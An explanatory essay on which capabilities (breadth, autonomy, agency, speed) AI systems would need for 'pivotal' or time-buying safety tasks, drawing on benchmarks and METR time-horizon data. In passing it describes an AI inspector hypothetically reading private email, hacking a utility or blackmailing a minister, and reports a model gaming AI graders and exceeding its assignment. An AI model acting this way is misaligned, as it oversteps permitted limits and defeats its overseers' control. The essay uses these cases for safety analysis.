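# Generality, autonomy and speed as separate demands of strategic AI tasks

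## The tasks in question and what they could demand of an AI system

A strategic AI task is a job that people give to an advanced AI system to reduce the danger from other AI systems, usually later and stronger ones. The main danger here is *misalignment*, in which a system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is a nuisance in a chatbot, but people could lose control of the world, or their lives, if a system that can outthink them is misaligned. Proposals for preventing this often rely on AI for part of the work.

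Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a blunt case for using AI to counter the dangers of AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a careful developer who declines to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as able as people at all kinds of tasks) only gains time, because the necessary chips are widely available and the algorithms keep being improved and published. He estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He adds that building a system as weak and harmless as a sponge wouldn't stop another laboratory from building a dangerous one six months later. On his argument, the remaining option is for whoever first has a powerful system they can trust to use it to prevent others from causing such a disaster.

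Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a less dramatic argument. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do a growing share of the work of making AI more capable. If people working on safety cannot use the same labour, they will probably fall behind. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period of development in which AI systems can already help enormously with safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. A slowdown during that period is more useful than an earlier one because AI systems can do safety work in the extra time. He is not sure whether anyone will benefit from the sweet spot, or for how long.

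### Buying time and ending the risk

A *time-buying task* delays dangerous AI or slows its spread without removing the danger. For example, two governments might both prefer to develop AI slowly but race anyway because neither can check on the other. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a survey of helpful AI uses from the research group Forethought, includes AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they saw. If the inspectors work, a treaty between the governments holds and the race slows. The survey also includes negotiation software, and AI help with information security, which could keep powerful models from spreading.

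A *risk-ending task* is one that, once completed, prevents anyone from building dangerous AI or prevents dangerous AI from doing catastrophic harm. The usual example is building a machine that destroys every GPU (the kind of chip on which most AI runs) in the world. Yudkowsky uses this example to indicate how hard such a task would be and does not recommend doing it.

### What a pivotal act is

Yudkowsky calls what the leader must do a *pivotal act*, an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. He wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference work. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the definition as covering "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021 researchers had settled on using the term to mean a good event that upsets the gameboard, either by securing a win or by making one drastically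 more likely.

Yudkowsky calls this a guarded term, meaning one that he asks others not to stretch. He expects that people who learn their favourite project will not change the outcome will be tempted to argue that it is relevant anyway. For example, they might argue that research on unemployed truck drivers could help the economy, which could make countries less hostile to one another, which could make an AI arms race easier to prevent. Each step is possible, but the project is one small influence among very many, and the outcome would hardly differ without it.

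He also illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Someone deals until an ace turns up. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that makes the dealer 1 percent slower is not pivotal either.

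Raemon complains that people stretch "pivotal act" to cover anything that buys time by delaying AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter on the post replied that a delay does count if it comes with a way to use it, which seems right. If a second plan will succeed provided that humanity survives for six years, then a six-year delay is enough. The commenter also noted that Yudkowsky's own examples tend to allow as much delay as anyone needs. So whether a task buys time or ends the risk depends partly on how long the delay lasts. A machine that destroyed the world's GPUs once and then let the factories start up again would only buy time.

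Not every pivotal act ends the risk. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. This doesn't delay anyone or remove the danger, but it gives each copy about 27 years to think about the danger in a single day.

Yudkowsky uses this definition to ask which pivotal act could be done by an AI that is much safer to build because it can't do certain other things. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe. A more serious candidate is an AI in a sealed box that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its operators picked beforehand. That may well be safe too, but nobody has thought of a theorem whose proof would save the world. He suspects that most tasks worth doing need general ability.

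Some people would drop this frame altogether. Carlsmith thinks the improvement could come from a very large number of separate actions by different parties, "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for reaching the same end through a process that many institutions share, on the grounds that a single laboratory planning to do it alone would set up dangerous relations with other laboratories and with militaries. MIRI itself shifted its strategy in 2023 towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. The question of what the AI must be able to do remains under all of these approaches, because somebody has to verify a halt and even small tasks have requirements.

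### Why "how capable?" is too coarse a question

Discussions of these tasks usually treat the capability they require as a single quantity. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that his GPU example indicates the "rough power level" needed to prevent other people's AGI. Carlsmith's sweet spot is likewise a range on a single scale of capability, although he allows that helping with coordination might take less capability than alignment research does. Another commenter under Raemon's post objected that thinking in terms of pivotal acts encourages people to sort systems into strong ones, which can perform such an act, and weak ones, which cannot, and then to base every other distinction on that one.

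An AI system that inspects treaty compliance has to know about chips, electricity bills, contract law and how officials conceal things. It could apply this knowledge one question at a time, with a human expert reading every answer and signing every report. A system that defends a computer network against an automated attack needs expertise in only one field, but it may have to act before anyone could read a report. A single capability score would hide this difference. It would also mislead developers, who might give a system more of every capability than the job needs, including whatever makes such systems dangerous.

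Several quantities need separating, then.

*Generality*, or breadth, is the range of work that a system does competently. *Skill level* is how well it does a given kind of work. A chess engine plays far better than any grandmaster, but chess is the only kind of work it does.

*Autonomy* is how much a system does, and for how long, without a human directing or approving it. A system with a *human in the loop* is towards the low end, because a person must approve or carry out the consequential steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much autonomy a system is given from how reliably it uses it. A system with broad permissions may fail at long tasks, while a much more capable one may work under close supervision. A common measure of the ability to do long tasks is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured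 by how long the task takes a skilled human.

A system that is highly skilled at each step may still be unable to complete long tasks. Anthony Aguirre (2025) calculates in *Keep the Future Human* that a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job without error only about half the time. By the same calculation, it would finish a 100-step job without error about one time in twenty. It might still be an excellent assistant if a person caught its mistakes.

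*Agency* is the disposition and ability to pursue goals in the world over long periods, whether or not anyone has permitted it. An operator can take away a system's autonomy by changing its permissions, but doing so does not remove any agency the system has.

*Speed* is how fast a system thinks, reacts and completes work compared with humans, and *scale* is how many copies or actions run at once. Slow copies cannot respond to an attack that is over in a second, however many of them there are. People often confuse speed with scale because a thousand copies get through a pile of documents sooner than one does.

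Even a careful scale for one of these quantities can partly measure another. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which profiles AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, describes the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation. The human driver does less as the levels rise from 0, and a Level 4 car already drives without any intervention under specific conditions. Level 5 extends this to all conditions, which is closer to a gain in breadth than in autonomy.

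### Aguirre's three circles

Aguirre, a physicist who directs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, drew the best-known diagram of how such properties combine. Its three overlapping circles stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (the scope and breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks, or roughly skill level). He places AGI where all three overlap and reads the letters as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". When he published the diagram in March 2025, he thought that only humans occupied that region, and he argues that the most acute risks arise there. He proposes that developers of systems strong in all three respects face strict liability, which means they are liable for harm even if no one proves fault. Developers whose systems are weak, narrow or passive could claim milder treatment.

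*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that came out of an international scientific meeting, uses the same diagram and supplies examples:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein-folding model (AlphaFold) | low | low | high |
| A robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| A future self-driving car better than any human driver | high | low | high |
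| AGI | high | high | high |

The car in the table would be highly skilled and drive itself, but the drafters see a negligible risk of losing control of it because its abilities are so narrow. They consider systems with all three traits the hardest to align or control. Their remedies involve withholding one trait, for instance narrowing a model by having it unlearn a hazardous field of knowledge.

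Withholding one trait may be harder than it looks in the drawing. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one of the three tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo also debated in 2021 whether a system can have broad ability without independently pursuing goals.

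Aguirre's diagram has no circle for speed, which he addresses separately through limits on computation. He proposes a legal cap on the rate at which an AI system may compute while running, starting at 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations per second, and describes hardware that could enforce it. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 model spent 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations on each of a set of puzzles that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds, so it would have needed about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second to match their speed. On those early-2025 figures, the cap would hold that model to roughly human speed on that kind of problem. Better algorithms would allow faster thinking under the same cap, and he accepts that it might have to be lowered.

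In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, he uses speed as an argument against the possibility of control. Jack Clark (2025) relays the analogy in *Import AI 435*: a human chief executive runs a company whose human employees operate fifty times faster, so a year at the company passes in about a week for the executive. The employees need not be cleverer or more versatile than the executive for this difference to make the executive's authority doubtful, which is a reason to count speed separately from the three properties in the diagram.

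### Two claims to test

If an AI system can have generality, autonomy or speed without the others, strategic tasks may differ in kind as well as in difficulty. One claim is that buying time mainly requires generality, with humans in the loop, while ending the risk requires autonomous action at scale. If so, a developer could build an AI that is good at inspecting treaty compliance without building one that can act across the world unsupervised. The claim would be wrong if the useful ways of buying time required fast, unsupervised action, or if people could end the risk themselves by following an AI's designs.

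The other claim is that a single property accounts for most of the danger from misalignment. If so, a developer could limit that property and let the others increase. Aguirre's diagram suggests instead that the worst danger comes from the combination of all three properties, and that a developer could reduce it by limiting any one of them.

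## How much breadth a task needs

Listing the kinds of competence a task needs, with a minimum skill level for each, is more useful to a developer than saying it needs "a lot of generality", which does not tell them what to build. The list shows how much breadth the task needs, and the minimums show how much skill.

The AI arms inspector's job calls for four kinds of competence, and we can rate each from 0 (none) to 5 (as good as the best human specialists). The numbers are only for illustration.

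| | Chips | Electricity | Contract law | Concealment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the task | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| System A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| System B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

System A fails the task despite its higher average. It would handle the chip inventories and contracts very well but would not detect an official's lie about a second building. System B can do the task because it just meets the demand in every competence. In general, a system with ability *a<sub>i</sub>* in competence *i* can do a task that demands *d<sub>i</sub>* only if *a<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *d<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*, whatever its average ability.

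How much breadth a task demands of an AI system depends on what the people around the system can supply. If an experienced inspector handles the interviews, System A and the inspector together meet all four minimums, and the AI needs only three kinds of competence.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turned this idea into a working method called ADeLe. They wrote 18 scales that cover abilities such as logical reasoning and social understanding, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model uses the scales to rate what each test question demands. In their small example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The method predicts failure because the question needs 4 on the second ability and the system has only 2, even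 though the system's average ability is well above the average demand.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* sets a model's ability on each scale at the difficulty where the model succeeds half the time. The resulting profiles predict success fairly well. The ADeLe Team reports that, when the method is given one question GPT-4o answers correctly and one it gets wrong, both from tasks held back from the fitting, it ranks the two correctly about 85 percent of the time. But Zhou and colleagues used test questions with known answers, whereas a profile for treaty inspection would rest on somebody's judgement. A government would also be unlikely to accept an inspector that was right only half the time.

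### Grading and measuring breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth on a ladder. Their examples date from early 2025 or before.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
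| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

The ladder grades a system by how many domains it covers but doesn't specify how good the system must be in each, so ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade even though Claude was much better.

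Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) rates skill explicitly, using a grid with columns for narrow and general systems and rows for levels of performance. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. The paper classes AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso and the chatbots of the time as general but only "Emerging", roughly as skilled as an unskilled person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes and notes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that DeepMind treats generality as all or nothing.

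DeepMind defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance, so a model's generality depends on the level chosen. A chatbot might give passable advice on a thousand subjects but expert advice on only six. Strategic tasks complicate this because they require a different level of performance for each competence.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems separately on ten domains, worth 10 points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities divide up. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system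 could score 90 with that zero and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, which is the same problem System A has. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. Speed is one of the ten domains, so a system can gain points by getting faster.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build the penalty for imbalance into the total. He replaces the ordinary average of the *n* domain scores *s<sub>i</sub>* with a generalised mean:

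*M<sub>p</sub>* = ( (1/*n*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>* )<sup>1/*p*</sup>

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the result over *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 percent (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. GPT-5's single zero causes most of its drop, because it brings the mean close to zero for nearly all negative values of *p* in that range.

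That is closer to how tasks work, but it still treats every domain as necessary. An arms inspector doesn't need a sense of rhythm, which is part of the auditory domain. Whether a system can do a task depends on its lowest score, relative to the required minimum, among the competences that task needs.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose DeepMind's newer scheme, which tests systems on ten mental faculties and gives no overall score. For each faculty, it reports the share of a sample of adults that the system outperforms. Speed is measured separately. They acknowledge large gaps in the available tests, including those for learning and social cognition. Catching a lying official would depend on social cognition, so the inspector's most doubtful ability is, for now, also one of the hardest to test.

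### Whether abilities rise together

Suppose a task needs ten kinds of competence, and next year's model has a 90 percent chance of reaching the minimum in each. The chance that it reaches all ten is about 35 percent (0.9<sup>10</sup>) if the abilities are independent, but 90 percent if they rise and fall together. So when abilities are independent, a broad task stays out of reach long after most of its parts have become easy.

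Test scores suggest that abilities mostly rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed for it, so it looks like general capability. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics,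 and the top scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for these numbers. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives every skill, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had worked hard on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a related point that François Chollet made in 2019, that enough training data can produce skill at a test without producing any general power of reasoning.

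This distinction matters for strategic tasks because some of them need skills that few customers pay for, such as spotting doctored electricity records. In a deep world, a developer could expect such a skill to improve along with everything else, but in a contingent world somebody has to train it deliberately.

The correlations are also somewhat suspect. Epoch points out that a comparison spanning many years will show high correlations between almost any tests, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything. The ADeLe Team adds that this kind of analysis can't detect an ability that all the models have or that all of them lack, since it finds abilities only through differences between models. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal that the ability exists, let alone that a task might depend on it.

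The models of late 2026 are far stronger but still uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That gap is small. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a bigger one when Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that led its overall index.

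The gaps have also changed in kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but they are harder to describe because simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. Few task lists would include understanding the request, though almost every task requires it.

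A model with high average ability will therefore probably do well on a typical task, but it may still fall short of one of the minimums that a particular task sets. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that a very good model can still be hard to use productively if its weak spots are hard to predict. The team running an arms inspection, for example, would want to know which of the model's answers to double-check.

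### Breadth from a collection of services

The breadth a task needs may not have to come from a single system. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler described a growing collection of AI services, guided by people, each with a focused job such as translating or designing a protein. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task. Drexler counted that as general intelligence, even though no part of it was an agent with broad aims of its own. In the inspector's case, four specialised systems would each meet one minimum, and a human inspector would combine their findings.

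Narrow systems also have an advantage in skill. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that a system with limited resources does better at a task if it doesn't have to use those resources on unrelated tasks. They say that even humans aren't general, because people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution. They want researchers to aim for the ability to learn new tasks quickly.

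The problem with Drexler's picture is that combining the services' results may itself be the general skill. In the example, this means recognizing that a clause in a lease explains an odd electricity bill, and that the explanation contradicts what an official said on Tuesday. None of the four services can do this, because each has only part of the evidence. An AI system that does it is broad, and if a person does it instead, the arrangement is limited to the connections a person can find and the speed at which they can find them.

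Drexler answers that organisations already divide this work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes some teams drawing up plans, others choosing between them, and others carrying out limited parts. He observes that spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything about them. In the AI version, several models would propose competing plans, other models would look for flaws, people would choose a plan, and specialised systems would carry it out within set budgets.

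The success of a Moon programme proves that nobody has to know everything, but not that a system of narrow parts is enough. The programme's engineers are specialists by occupation, but each has general human intelligence and can make sense of an unexpected question from the office next door.

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one kind of model, the language model, can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He has conceded that this weakens his case that a single broad system would be too complicated to build, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. He replies that general ability makes focused roles easier to fill. Developers can take one broad model and give each copy a limited job.

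That plan is workable, but it limits what each system does without limiting what it is able to do. A protein-folding model can't negotiate a treaty even if its operators allow it to. A broad model assigned to protein folding might be able to, and only its instructions, training and permissions keep it to that task.

Researchers who measure breadth disagree about whether to count abilities that a model gets from tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, although they accept that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues call some uses of tools "contortions", such as searching a database to make up for a model's unreliable recall, and they think these give an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues' approach makes more sense for a strategic task, because whether the treaty holds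 depends on what the whole system can do. Anyone worried about what the model could do outside that system would also want it tested on its own.

### Breadth of knowledge and breadth of search

People who think about pivotal acts have a rule for limiting these demands, called the *minimality principle*. It assumes that when someone builds the first sufficiently advanced AI, each small increase in its power will bring a small increase in danger. The builders should therefore choose the least dangerous plan that will stop the next such systems from causing a catastrophe. Under this principle, a plan's danger depends more on the kind of thinking it requires from the AI than on how risky its physical steps look.

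This can reverse the usual safety ranking of plans. A plan to build an alarming machine might require an AI to think only about materials and engineering, while a quiet diplomatic plan might require one that is very good at predicting and influencing politicians. The diplomatic plan is much safer by ordinary standards but could be worse under the minimality principle. This weakens the hope that buying time is the gentler job, since much of it is diplomacy.

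A search for ways to reach a goal is especially worrying when it draws on every domain at once. Suppose operators ask a system to make sure a treaty holds. The worst it can produce is a bad analysis if it looks for strategies only within the analysis of electricity records. But if it may use anything it knows, its options include breaking into the power company's computers and blackmailing the energy minister. The operators would then have to foresee and forbid bad strategies in every field the system understands, and it may understand some fields better than they do.

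The remedy is to keep routine searches inside one domain and to make wider searches rare and visible to the programmers. The system would need explicit permission for each wide search, and people would check the results before it continued.

This remedy limits search but not knowledge. A good translation system has to know something about medicine, law, football and cooking, because people write about all of them, but it uses this knowledge only to choose words in another language. Drexler uses the same example to argue that almost unlimited knowledge of the world is compatible with tightly limited behaviour. The arms inspector could work this way too. It needs to know about chips, contracts and lying officials to judge whether a set of records is consistent, but it never has to work out what would make the treaty succeed.

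It is less certain that a narrow question keeps a broad model's search narrow. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. He also finds that it often goes beyond its assignment. This is one commentator's verdict on one model, but that model had instructions and still searched for other ways to get a high mark.

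## How much independence a task needs

Mowshowitz's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra often goes beyond its assignment concerns its independence more than its breadth. People use "autonomy" for at least three kinds of independence, and a strategic task may need only one of them.

Suppose the operators of an AI arms inspector leave it alone for a week with a data centre's electricity records. It has *permission* to work unsupervised, but it may lack the *ability* to work unaided, and within days it may lose track of which meters it has checked. If it concludes that the company's private email would settle the matter and finds a way to read it, it is showing *agency*, because it is pursuing a goal by means that nobody permitted.

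Operators can change a system's permissions in a minute. Its ability changes more slowly, mostly when developers train a better model or build better tools around it. Agency is the hardest of the three to observe, because a system that is allowed to do everything it tries never has to exceed its permissions. Agency has more chances to show during long unaided runs, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model built for such runs had behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests missed.

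### Grades of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5. An A.0 system can act only as a person dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of them, but a person must stay ready to take over. An A.3 system does most tasks independently and relies on a person for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does so in all circumstances, with no oversight or control. They place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, and a Waymo car at A.4.

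This ladder mixes ability with permission. A system could be at A.2 because it makes too many mistakes to be left alone, or because its operators are cautious. In the first case the system needs to be improved, but in the second its operators only need to change its settings.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat the two as separate in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they grade it on five levels by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they describe how one model with one set of tools would handle the same request at each level. Their example is a request for a study of generative AI's economic effects, but the levels apply equally well to the arms inspector.

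| Level | The user's role | How an inspection would run |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The human inspector plans and leads the work, and asks the AI for help with particular records |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the human can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The AI plans and does the work, and asks the human for expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The AI asks only when it is stuck or when a step, such as filing a report, needs a signature |
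| L5 | Observer | The AI does everything, and the human can read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. This capacity depends partly on a system's tools. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is a program that can only use a calculator but does so all day without supervision. An operator can reduce agency in their sense by taking tools away, but the system might still be disposed to pursue goals.

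DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" links autonomy more closely to generality. As *Defining AI Agents* summarises it, systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their general capabilities grow. A more capable system could use more autonomy well, but nobody has to grant it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned.

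The phrase "human in the loop" can describe any level from L1 to L4, and the protection the human provides varies greatly across those levels. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs one click of approval to do the same. A safety test that counts only unaided success would flag only the L5 agent, though the two pose similar risks if the user will approve anyway.

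### Measuring the ability to work unaided

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of unaided ability, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, although METR has to estimate some lengths. An AI agent then attempts each task six separate times, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

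The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. In the formula that METR (2026) uses, the horizon for a success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, and let *β* be 1 to keep the sums easy. Its 80 percent horizon is 10 hours, and its 99 percent horizon is about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. But a strategic task may well need that kind of reliability, and the headline figure is a poor guide to it.

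The 50 percent horizon has grown quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By early 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR later warned that this set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

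METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it estimated a doubling every 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023.

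A week-long horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people are also new to the task, more like a freelancer than an employee who knows the project. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

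The November update tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An arms inspector's work is probably more like these tasks than debugging.

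Statisticians have also found problems with the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend in horizons is also more reliable than any particular model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in those times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

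*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with records of how agents perform on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from using an 80 percent threshold. If one request in five fails because it is vague or impossible, even very short tasks will barely reach 80 percent, and the horizon will be tiny however well the model handles long tasks. But real operators give vague instructions too, so this is only a partial defence of the extrapolated horizons.

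The Remote Labor Index measures finished work more directly. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) give AI agents real paid freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is rapid progress for one year, but GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of about a week on METR's tasks, still falls short on roughly four out of five freelance projects.

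### How much independence people grant

The best recent data on how much AI agents are allowed to do on their own come from AI companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the figure at 5.7 agent days per researcher by October, and reports that more than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. With that much work under way, researchers have to let agents take some steps unwatched.

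Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But from March to October, the unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour ones. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate.

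How much independence operators give an agent matters because its success rate varies widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A sensible operator would give the agents a lot of independence on the checks and very little on the coding.

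Anthropic instead measures how much work Claude leads, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, which made the engineer an approver (L4).

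These users are in an unusually good position to let an AI work independently, because they are experts in the work they delegate and can often run the code to see whether it works. A diplomat who receives an AI's assessment of a foreign government's honesty has no similar way to test it.

### The arithmetic of review

In Aguirre's example, a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would rarely finish a 100-step job without an error. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance rises to about 37 percent (0.99<sup>100</sup>), and a 90 percent chance would require about 99.9 percent accuracy per step.

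A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time is more likely than not to fail a 100-step job if it works alone. If a reviewer checks its work after every ten steps, it gets through each block without an error about 90 percent of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>). If the reviewer catches every failure and has the block redone, each block takes about 1.1 attempts on average, so the system completes the whole job correctly with about eleven reviews.

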